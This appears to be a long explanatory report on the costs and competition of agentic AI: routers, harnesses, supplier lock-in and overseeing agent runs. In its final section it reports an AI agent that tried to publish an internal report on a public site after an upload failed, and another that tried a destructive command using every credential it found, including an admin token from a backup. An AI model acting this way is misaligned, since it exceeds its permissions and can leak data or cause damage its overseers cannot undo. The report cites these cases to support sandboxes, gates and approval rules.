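The shop may well want to change the model, because prices differ enormously. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives prices of $0.05 and $0.40 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. But the shop pays for every token a model uses, including those in failed attempts, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more overall.

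Agarwal and colleagues gave eight models the same 9,746 requests, which tested whether a model chose the right tools and filled in their inputs correctly. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price but cost 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano, because it used more tokens. GPT-5.4's list price was 7% higher per output token and 43% higher per input token than GPT-5.3-chat's, but its average request cost 71% more, and it was slightly less accurate.

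### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose one attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the checker accepts a share q of attempts. The expected cost of an accepted result is

(a + c) / q

If the checker accepts one attempt in five, an accepted result takes five attempts and five checks on average. The table compares a strong model and a cheap one on the same task.

| | Strong model | Cheap model |
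|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| One automatic check | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Cost per accepted result | $2.75 | $4.00 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 1.3% | 21% |
| Cost per right result if a $10 review catches every mistake | $12.92 | $17.73 |
| Cost per accepted result without review, if each wrong one costs $50 | $3.41 | $14.53 |

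The cheap model would need an acceptance rate of 29% to match the strong one's cost per accepted result. The same threshold applies if the shop tries the cheap model once and uses the strong one only after a failure. At 20%, that plan costs $3.00 per accepted result, still more than using the strong model alone. Limiting attempts doesn't change the cost per accepted result, but it leaves some tasks unfinished. With five independent attempts per task, the cheap model would fail on a third of tasks and the strong model on almost none.

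The last three rows assume that the check accepts 5% of wrong results from either model. By the retry formula, the cheap model then has far more false acceptances because it submits many more wrong results to the check. A strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch, but even if the check accepted 30% of them, only 11% of the strong model's accepted results would be wrong.

These mistakes also affect whether a person should review the work. A $10 review of the strong model's work saves money only if a wrong result costs more than about $770, compared with about $65 for the cheap model's work.

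### Choosing a model at each step

The steps of a workflow can differ widely in difficulty, and each can use a different model. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, write code for a physics analysis. It succeeded in 58% of attempts at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background and 74% at sorting the events into categories. If a run had to get all three right and the failures were independent, it would succeed 38% of the time. Data preparation has the most room for improvement from a stronger model, but many of the failures there came from missing information about the data files, which a better prompt could supply at almost no cost.

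A router chooses the model for each step automatically. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, built one that classifies each step before the model call. It considers the type of task (such as planning or formatting), how much reasoning the instruction seems to need, the number of tool calls, the required output format and how full the context is. Classification takes under five milliseconds.

To train the router, Paul and Nandy tried four models on every step of 6,250 runs. They labelled each step with the cheapest model whose result came within 2% of the best model's. Because a weak model's output becomes part of the next model's input, they labelled each step as if the earlier steps had also used the cheapest models that met this threshold. They then tested the router on 2,400 other runs against a baseline that used GPT-4o for every step.

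| Method | How it chooses | Quality kept | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | Picks a strong or weak model for each step, based on people's preferences in chats | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| FrugalGPT | Tries the cheapest model first and moves up until it is confident | 96.8% | 44.1% |
| DAAO | Estimates one difficulty for the whole run | 98.1% | 36.2% |
| Budget-Aware Routing | Picks a strong or weak model for each step, with training on whole runs | 95.6% | 52.7% |
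| AgentRouter | Picks one of four models for each step | 97.3% | 71.8% |

Only 14% of the steps needed GPT-4o. AgentRouter saved least on code (63.8%), where 26% of the steps needed GPT-4o. The router picked the cheapest adequate model 85% of the time. At about eight steps per run, about 27% of runs would have had no wrong choice if the errors were independent. Quality held up partly because the training penalized choosing a model that was too weak more than one that was too strong, so many errors only wasted money.

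These savings may not carry over to current agents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024. The method also works only if the sequence of steps is known or can be estimated in advance, which rules out an agent that decides what to do as it goes. In the test, the system compared finished runs with the correct answers and reran failed steps on GPT-4o. A real user doesn't have the correct answers and would need a model to judge the results. Fewer than 4% of runs triggered this correction, but that is large compared with a reported quality loss of 2.7%.

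Switchcraft, the router that Agarwal and colleagues built, doesn't need a plan because it chooses a model separately at each turn. It reads the user's latest message, the names of the tools and their inputs, and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens. For each of eight models, it estimates the chance of a correct tool call, then picks the cheapest model whose chance is high enough. If no model seems likely to succeed, it returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification.

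Switchcraft made the right tool call for 78.3% of requests at $2,750 per million. The best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, was right for 75.6% at about $6,620. Choosing models at random cost about as much as Switchcraft but was right for only 66.9%. The models, which also included GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, are newer than AgentRouter's, but their makers have since replaced most of them.

GPT-5-nano, however, has the lowest cost per correct call. It was right 67.8% of the time at $290 per million requests, or about $0.0004 per correct call, compared with $0.0035 for Switchcraft. GPT-5-nano is therefore the better choice if a free check catches every mistake and the agent can try again. If mistakes can't be caught, Switchcraft is cheaper when each wrong call costs more than about two cents.

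Building the router also costs money. Agarwal and colleagues spent about $2,300 running the training requests through all eight models, which Switchcraft recovers after about 600,000 model calls. If the shop handles 2,000 refund requests a month with ten model calls each, recovering the money would take two and a half years. Switchcraft also needs retraining whenever its set of models changes. On a benchmark left out of its training, it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 at a seventh of the cost, but a simple method that looked up similar past requests was just as accurate.

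### Later steps and lost savings

The harm from choosing too weak a model depends on whether later steps can correct its errors. In one of Switchcraft's test cases, the agent must look up a share price and then place an order. A model that skips the look-up may submit an invented price, and later steps may not be able to undo the order. But Dai and colleagues found that later stages of their workflows often repaired earlier errors, for instance when one agent wrote code and another refined it. A cheap model is therefore safer for a draft that someone will check than for a payment.

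Their system, Aragog, uses this tolerance for errors. When a request arrives, Aragog predicts which assignments of models to stages should be as accurate as using the largest model throughout. Before each stage, it chooses among the remaining assignments based on how busy each model is, because a large model on an idle machine can answer sooner than a small model with a long queue.

Aragog handled 43% to 76% more requests than a system that chose the models when each request arrived and did not change them, and 78% to 217% more than one that used the same assignment of models to steps for every request. Its accuracy stayed within 2% of the most expensive assignment's. The other two systems had perfect information about which assignments would be accurate, which made the comparison harder for Aragog. The models, mainly Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, are outdated. The gains go to whoever runs the machines,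 so a customer who pays by the token would benefit only if the supplier passed them on.

Customers who pay by the token have to consider caching when they switch models. Suppliers charge much less for input that a model has recently processed, and an agent resends most of its history with every call. Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long and the current model costs $10 per million tokens for new input and $1 per million for cached input. Resending the history to that model costs $0.10. Sending it to a model that costs $2 per million for new input costs $0.20, because that model has nothing cached.

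In Agarwal and colleagues' test, choosing a model at every turn was still worthwhile with caching. Keeping the current model for as long as it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more at similar accuracy. But half of their requests were shorter than about 86 tokens. For a coding agent with a long history, switching models between tasks probably makes more sense than switching between steps.

### Training a small model on a fixed procedure

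If the same procedure runs thousands of times, a team can train a small model to follow it instead of sending the instructions with every call. Dennis, Patil and colleagues did this for travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026). They drew each procedure as a flowchart and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations that followed the flowchart's paths. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the travel conversations and 8-billion-parameter models on the other two sets.

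The larger models scored 87% to 98% as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the whole procedure in its prompt. They cost 296 times less than Sonnet per conversation for Zoom support and 462 times less for insurance, where the long procedure made every Sonnet prompt expensive. Each model cost $50 to $80 to set up.

These savings assume that the GPU, the chip that runs the model, is always busy. Dennis and colleagues priced it at $2.50 an hour, or about $1,800 a month if a company rents it full time. The large model cost $0.103 per Zoom conversation, so renting the GPU becomes cheaper only above about 17,500 conversations a month. At 2,000 conversations a month, the large model would cost about $200.

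The quality scores are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations, played the customers and judged the results, though GPT-4.1 gave similar scores as a second judge. In one conversation that received full marks for task success, the travel model said that Kyoto's Gion Festival, which is held in July, takes place in late May or early June.

Each change to the procedure requires retraining, which takes 30 to 50 minutes with eight fast GPUs or three to four hours with one. That is manageable for a refund policy that changes twice a year. If the policy changes daily, retraining could cost over $1,500 a month, and the company would have to test a new model each time. Dennis and colleagues suggest a quick check of 50 conversations, but even if none of them failed, that would only suggest a failure rate below about 6%. A rule that must take effect immediately, such as a stop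 on refunds for a recalled product, belongs in the prompt or in ordinary software. The method also doesn't suit work without a fixed procedure, such as writing the payment client.

### How much the harness matters

A model's score and cost also depend on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses on game-like puzzles whose rules the player must discover. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

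| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, were published on the same day, and the higher score cost less. In both harnesses, maximum effort was the cheapest setting, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. In the standard harness, lower effort settings cost more and scored worse.

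OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness.

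In a large coding test, the choice of harness affected success much less than the choice of model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results varied by chance. In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness.

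There were exceptions, but they didn't favour one harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer of the easier problems than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 14 percentage points more of the hardest problems than mini-SWE-agent.

The difference in cost between Claude Code and OpenCode depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, so each additional success cost about 25 yuan, if the difference in successes wasn't chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by only 8%.

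Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and the harness never shortened the history.

Lost information may explain why the puzzles and the coding problems gave such different results. A coding agent's work remains in the project's files, and all three coding harnesses keep much of the history. The harness also matters for code when the context is small. Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context in *Same Model, Different Harness*. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the agent stalled raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169.

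A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can make the harness look weak. Liu and Han report that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Cost figures can also be wrong. *Harness or Model?* (2026) recalculated all its costs from raw records after a review found a defect in how it handled token counts. The shop should therefore run its own tasks in each harness at least twice and compare the reported costs with the supplier's bill.

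### The trend in the price of a task

Tasks that models can already do are quickly getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running benchmarks by multiplying the tokens models used by the prices at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, prices fell about half as fast. The researchers attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

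An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues found that token prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is lower because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the earliest years and include many more models. Their estimate for coding is the least certain, because it rests on only 19 models, and the data are now nearly a year old.

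Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Customers who keep giving agents the same work should therefore pay less each year, but those who always use the newest model for the hardest work may pay more.

Cheaper model attempts reduce the cost of a finished task by a smaller percentage when a person has to check the result. If the strong model's $2.00 attempt became 5 to 10 times cheaper, an automatically accepted result would cost $0.50 to $0.75 instead of $2.75. With the $10 review, a right result would still cost $10.64 to $10.89 instead of $12.92, and nearly all of that would pay for the reviewer's time.

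## How competition between AI suppliers changes

Prices have fallen partly because suppliers, the companies that sell access to models, compete with one another. In single-model use, they compete on each answer. A customer can put the same question to two models, keep the better answer and send the next question to either, because the customer has built nothing around them. But a customer who wants finished multi-step work has usually built prompts, tools and tests around one or more models, and the result depends on all of these.

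### When customers get the same answer

Even for single answers, the model with the best score may not win the most customers. Suppose several rival shops each ask a model to name a gift card promotion. If two shops end up with the same name, it attracts less attention for both. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses game theory to study markets like this, in which users lose when their outputs coincide. An output worth d to a lone user is worth

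d / C^γ

to each of C users who produce it. If γ is 1, they split its value equally, and a higher γ makes coincidence more costly. Raghavan assumes that users can make a model's outputs more or less varied but can't change which outputs are likelier than others. Customers of the same model therefore tend to get similar outputs.

Suppose one name is worth 3 and another 2, and two shops split the value if they choose the same one. A lone shop would always take the first name. With two shops, each should take it 80% of the time, because at that rate a shop earns the same on average from either name. Their combined earnings would be highest if each took it only 60% of the time. Competition makes outputs more varied, but less varied than would be best for the shops as a group.

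Raghavan also proves that a model can end up with fewer users than its rival even if every user would prefer it when no one else was using either. In a simplified example, model A produces a usable name 90% of the time, always the same one. Model B produces a usable name 70% of the time, spread evenly over seven names, including A's. Every usable name is worth 1, and shops that share a name split its value. The table gives the average value per shop if all the shops use the same model.

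| Number of shops | All use model A | All use model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

If five shops can each choose a model, one settles on A and four settle on B, because no shop would then gain by switching.

Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a given category that begins with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. In the main experiments, players who gave the same answer split the point instead. He sampled answers from six small open models, had a seventh model judge whether they were valid, and calculated which model players would choose. Llama 3.1 was best for a lone player, with 92% valid answers compared with 68% for Phi-3.5, but with more players, a clear majority would choose Phi-3.5. Allowing more randomness widened Phi-3.5's range of valid answers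 but mostly added to the range of wrong answers from Llama 3.1.

In every pairing of the six models, both models kept some users once there were enough players. Switching models also varied the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. The players were simulated and the models date from 2024, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show which of today's suppliers would benefit from it.

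Raghavan leaves open what happens when users draw several outputs and choose one, as many agentic workflows do. In the gift card example, the effect depends on how the shops choose. Suppose each of the five shops draws 20 names from model B. If each shop picks a usable name at random, the average value rises from 0.57 to 0.75, because almost no shop is left without a usable name. If every shop uses the same checker, which always ranks the seven names in the same order, most shops pick the same name and the average falls to 0.30. Drawing more outputs could therefore make customers' results more alike if they all buy the same checker.

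None of this matters for the payment client, because two shops lose nothing by having identical code. For work like that, suppliers compete on how often a run succeeds and how much it costs.

### Small leads on long runs

A small lead per step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose one supplier's model gets 99% of steps right and another's gets 98%. By the compounding formula, the first model has a 60.5% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right, and the second has a 36.4% chance. If the customer finds and repairs 80% of errors through testing, those chances rise to about 90% and 82%.

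The table also shows how much less the second supplier would have to charge per run to match the first one's cost per success. It assumes that a free check catches every failed run and that the customer can simply try again.

| Steps | Errors repaired | First supplier succeeds | Second supplier succeeds | Discount the second needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 50 | None | 60.5% | 36.4% | 40% |
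| 50 | 80% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 200 | None | 13% | 2% | 87% |
| 200 | 80% | 67% | 45% | 33% |

In single-model use, a 1% discount would make up for the difference, but on a run of 200 steps without repair, the second supplier would have to charge almost nothing. Good tests, which often belong to the customer, reduce the premium that the better supplier can charge. However, the calculation assumes the same repair rate for both models, and a stronger model would probably also repair more of its own errors.

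In an early and influential newsletter article in March 2024, Andrew Ng, the founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, wrote that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the HumanEval coding problems with a single answer and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. This suggested that a supplier with a weaker model could win with a better workflow, although GPT-4 could have used a loop too, and HumanEval's original tests accept some wrong programs. Suppliers now sell their own harnesses, so customers usually compare one loop with another.

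### Rival models in one product

Routing lets a developer buy models from several suppliers for one product. AgentRouter, for instance, sent only 14% of steps to its strongest model. A supplier can therefore stay in business by being the best or cheapest at one kind of step.

Rival models can be complements, meaning that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Suppose a coding tool spends $0.50 per run on a strong model for planning and $1.00 on a cheaper model for the many edits. If the cheaper model's supplier halves its price, a run costs $1.00 instead of $1.50. If customers then use the tool 40% more, the strong model's supplier also earns 40% more. This lasts only until the cheaper model is good enough to do the planning too.

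Lower prices may also lead customers to build longer workflows. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulated a market in which token prices suddenly halve. The simulated customers responded with deeper reasoning, more memory and more tool use. A 1% price cut went with about 1.42% more tokens, so total spending rose. If real customers behave this way, a price war needn't shrink the suppliers' combined revenue.

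*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, which offers many suppliers' models through one interface, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. New users and new agent products also contributed to this growth, so the figures don't show how much came from lower prices.

Suppliers' agents could also bid against each other for each piece of work. These auctions are still experimental, and He and colleagues list dynamic markets among the directions for future research. One difficulty is that a buyer has to know how likely each bidder is to succeed. In the earlier cost comparison, an accepted result cost $2.75 from the strong model and $4.00 from the cheap one. If the cheap model's bid gave its acceptance rate as 80% instead of the true 20%, its expected cost would appear to be $1.00 and it would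 win. Paying only for accepted results would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would also reward a bidder for wrong work that the checker accepts.

### The cost of switching

A customer with a working system has to spend time and money to move it to another supplier. The system's prompts contain corrections for one model's tendencies. Its harness may also suit that model, since the cheapest harness for one model isn't always the cheapest for another. The agent may have a memory of the customer's rules and past decisions, possibly stored in a format that only the current supplier's product can read. The customer also has to test the system again after any change of model.

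Suppose a rival supplier's model would save the shop $300 a month on refund requests. Adapting the prompts and tools would take 20 hours at $80 an hour, and rerunning the tests would cost $800. The savings would take eight months to cover the total of $2,400. Both suppliers may well have replaced their models by then, so the shop will probably stay. Its current supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than the rival without losing the shop's business.

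Open protocols reduce this cost. With the Model Context Protocol, the shop can connect the same tools to different suppliers' models instead of rebuilding each connection. The shop can also keep the agent's notes as plain text files in its own project. If these measures halved the 20 hours, the move would cost $1,600 and pay for itself in a little over five months. The shop would still have to rerun the tests.

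*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) uses a theoretical model to analyse how a supplier might respond to such costs. The supplier sets its fee and decides how much technical information and how many tools to publish. A company then builds a product on the supplier's AI model and learns how to adapt that model. Later, a rival supplier arrives. Publishing more helps the company use the first supplier's AI model, but some of the published material also makes the rival's easier to adopt.

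The first supplier's best strategy depends on how much the company learns from using the model. If the company learns little, the supplier charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the company will leave. If the company learns more, the supplier keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make leaving harder. If the company learns a great deal, the supplier lowers the fee to encourage heavy use, and the company's experience then keeps it from leaving even though the supplier publishes more. A low price may therefore mean that the supplier expects the customer to find switching hard later. The supplier has more trouble keeping a company that can apply its experience to a rival's model.

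### Learning from use

Customers' use of a model can also help the supplier improve it. The trace of the payment client records two wrong versions, the tests they failed and the edit that worked. Such a record is better training material than most single answers, which a customer may use or discard without telling the supplier. If more use improves the model and the improvement attracts more use, a small lead might grow by itself. Researchers call this a data flywheel.

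Zhang and Zhang look for the point at which one firm pulls ahead. In their model, a supplier's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate

ηQ − μD

where Q is the number of tokens it serves, η is how much useful data each token yields and μ is how fast old data lose their value. More data make the supplier's model more capable, and a more capable model wins a larger share of customers. If η/μ is below a threshold, small leads fade and the suppliers coexist. Above it, the leader's advantage grows until it has nearly the whole market.

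In a simulation with four suppliers, one of which started with 10% more data, the threshold was about 1.5. Zhang and Zhang set the ratio to 1.2 in the main version of the simulation because that is below the threshold. They didn't measure the ratio in any real market, so the simulation can't show which side of the threshold the real market is on.

There is also a problem with the theory behind the threshold. Zhang and Zhang's formula says that one firm pulls ahead if

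(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

Here N is the number of suppliers, θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, γ and α describe how data and computing power produce it, and δ is how quickly a supplier that falls behind loses value. When the stock of data is steady, a supplier gains as much data as it loses, so ηQ / μD equals 1 whatever η and μ are. With the paper's main values, the left side of the formula is then 1.58 and the right side is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts that one firm will pull ahead in the same market where the simulation shows four firms converging. The idea of a threshold may still be sound, but the figure of 1.5 deserves little weight.

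A market below the threshold can also become concentrated. In another simulation, with the ratio at 1.2, one supplier raised its research effort by 50% and had nearly the whole market within five years.

The theory also depends on assumptions that agentic workflows often break. It assumes that each customer chooses one supplier at a time, but a router can send the steps of one run to several. It also assumes that every supplier learns from everything it serves, but a customer's contract may forbid this. The most useful part of a trace, such as whether a programmer kept an edit, may go to the maker of the coding tool rather than to the model's supplier. The equations also leave out distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, although Zhang and Zhang mention it as a risk. Distillation lets a rival learn from the leader, which works against the flywheel.

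### When suppliers compete with their customers

Many companies sell products built on other companies' models, and a better model can make such a product unnecessary. Developers call a thin product of this kind a wrapper, and Zhang and Zhang call its situation the wrapper trap. They picture tasks ranked by difficulty. The model can do the easier ones alone, and the product earns money from those just beyond the model's ability. As models improve, they can do the easiest of these too, and the product has to add functions for harder tasks.

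The product's value shrinks if its yearly additions, as a share of what it already offers, are less than its ordinary ageing plus

ξg

where g is the yearly growth in what models can do and ξ is how far the product overlaps with it. If models improve by 10% a year and ξ is 0.2, the product loses 2% of its value to them each year. If they improve by 20% and ξ is 0.8, it loses 16%. A coding tool that mainly reruns tests until they pass would have a high ξ, while one that holds a customer's approvals and design rules would have a low one.

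In the simulation, model progress helped products with a ξ below 0.2. With ξ at 0.4 and growth of 20% a year, products lost more than 70% of their initial value within 15 years. These figures come from assumed values, not real companies' records. However, the hand-written examples that early agents needed did similarly lose value once suppliers trained the same behaviour into their models.

A supplier can also stop selling to a customer. This nearly happened in 2026 to Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November, and would supply no new models in the meantime.

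OpenAI cites trust as its reason for pulling its models from Cursor in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that the admission concerned distillation. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

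The decision threatened some of Cursor's users far more than Cursor itself. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. (Engadget reports 5% of customers, a different measure.) Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay separately, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would not work that way, including autocomplete, background agents, automations and the command-line tool. A programmer who only chatted with an OpenAI model could therefore have carried on much as before, while a team that had built automations around one would have had to change its model or its tool.

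The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the deal's financial terms.

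OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect an expensive purchase, but notes that nothing confirms either motive.

The dispute illustrates the competitive value of model outputs better than it illustrates the wrapper trap. OpenAI does sell a competing coding agent, Codex, but its stated objection was to Cursor's new owner. The owner of a tool like Cursor can see what each supplier's model produces and which results users keep. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of misusing this information, but a supplier that sells through a competitor's product gains customers and risks helping to train a rival model.

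The purchase also combined a model supplier with a company that builds on models. In Xu and colleagues' theory, this kind of merger removes the fee between the two, which encourages them to put more work into adapting the model. But it also commits the product to the supplier's own model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits customers if the company learns a lot from use, and can harm them if it learns little. SpaceX has so far avoided that commitment by keeping other suppliers' models in Grok Build, so the theory's prediction of possible harm doesn't yet apply.

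### One dominant supplier or many interchangeable ones

Zhang and Zhang argue that monopoly is "a property of the production technology itself". They doubt that breaking up a dominant firm would help, because the parts would recombine. The rising cost of the most capable models and the value of small leads on long runs support this view. Switching costs do too, because a supplier that wins a customer early can keep that customer even after a rival catches up.

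A coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations took the other side in an open letter in July 2026. As Xu and colleagues summarize it, the coalition argues that models anyone can download are easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and let customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build. Falling prices support this view, since customers who need only an older or smaller model can choose from many suppliers. Xu and colleagues also cite a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, though this doesn't show how many are used.

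Two surveys from 2025 suggest that many companies use several AI models but few change supplier. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37% of the companies surveyed used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. In the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of customers had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. These results fall between what we should see if models were easily interchangeable, with customers moving work between several suppliers as prices or quality change, and what we should see if one supplier were pulling ahead, with most customers settling on it.

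Both results can be true if a company uses one supplier for customer service and another for code, and finds it hard to replace either. The surveys can't confirm this, because they describe whole companies rather than individual workflows, and a company that uses five models may have fewer than five suppliers. The surveys are also more than a year old, and both firms that ran them invest in AI companies. Menlo's investments include Anthropic.

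OpenRouter's growth and Cursor's 5% figure add only a little evidence that models are interchangeable. Customers choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to other customers. Cursor's figure shows that a large product can depend very little on a leading supplier, but not how easily its users move between models. Better evidence would be each supplier's share of calls within the same workflow, before and after a price cut or a new release. So far, the usage data are stronger evidence against a single winner than for interchangeable models.

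Competition authorities have also avoided predicting a winner. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, concluded in *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024) that it was too early to say how competition would develop. It saw risks in limited access to data and computing power, and in links between companies at different stages of production. In its April 2024 update on foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned of three connected risks: companies that control scarce inputs might restrict access to them, powerful companies might use their position in other markets to limit customers' choice, and partnerships between leading companies might strengthen their market power. Both warnings came out before most of the agent products described here.

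The theorists disagree about what governments should do. Zhang and Zhang favour making a leading supplier share its feedback data with rivals, which would weaken the flywheel. Xu and colleagues studied a different requirement, under which suppliers must publish all the technical information and resources that help others build on their models. They found that this can backfire. A supplier may have been keeping its fee low to retain a customer, and if the requirement means it can no longer do so, it has no reason to keep the fee low. The customer may then pay more and invest less in its product. That problem can disappear if customers can take what they have learned to another supplier.

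## Overseeing runs and reviewing their results

Whichever supplier the shop uses, it has to oversee agents during a run as well as check their results. A single answer has no effect until someone uses it, but in a run of 300 actions an agent can send messages, spend money and delete data before there is a result to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Without that check, the report could have leaked, and nobody could have detected the leak by reading the report.

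By the compounding formula, if one action in 1,000 does damage, a run of 300 actions has a 26% chance of causing damage, and ten such runs have a 95% chance between them. Passing tests gives little protection against this, because tests check the finished code and not the actions that produced it.

### What the agents may reach

An agent can't misuse a password it doesn't have. To write the payment client, it needs a copy of the project, the tests and the provider's test mode, but not the key for live payments, the customer database or permission to change the shop's main code. Withholding these protects the shop if the agent misunderstands the task and limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

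Some limits on an agent are built into its harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, notes that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. An optional sandbox, a closed-off area for running commands, also restricts which files and network addresses the commands can use.

A written rule is weaker than a limit that software enforces. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a gate that blocked forbidden requests. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, an agent tried a destructive command with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times. The study is too small to support a firm conclusion about whether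 gates work better than rules, and it doesn't draw one. Still, teams should check a project for forgotten credentials before letting an agent work in it.

Tight limits take work to maintain. If the payment agent needs a new library from the internet, a sandbox without network access will block the download, and someone at the shop will have to change the settings. So most harnesses also have a way to approve individual actions.

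### Which actions need approval

Approval makes the most sense for actions that are useful but hard to undo. For the payment client, the rules might be:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read files, edit the agent's own copy, run the tests | Allow and log |
| Download a new library or contact a new website | Check automatically, and ask a person if the check objects |
| Add the new client to the shop's main code | A person reads the change first |
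| Charge a real card or change stored orders | No access |

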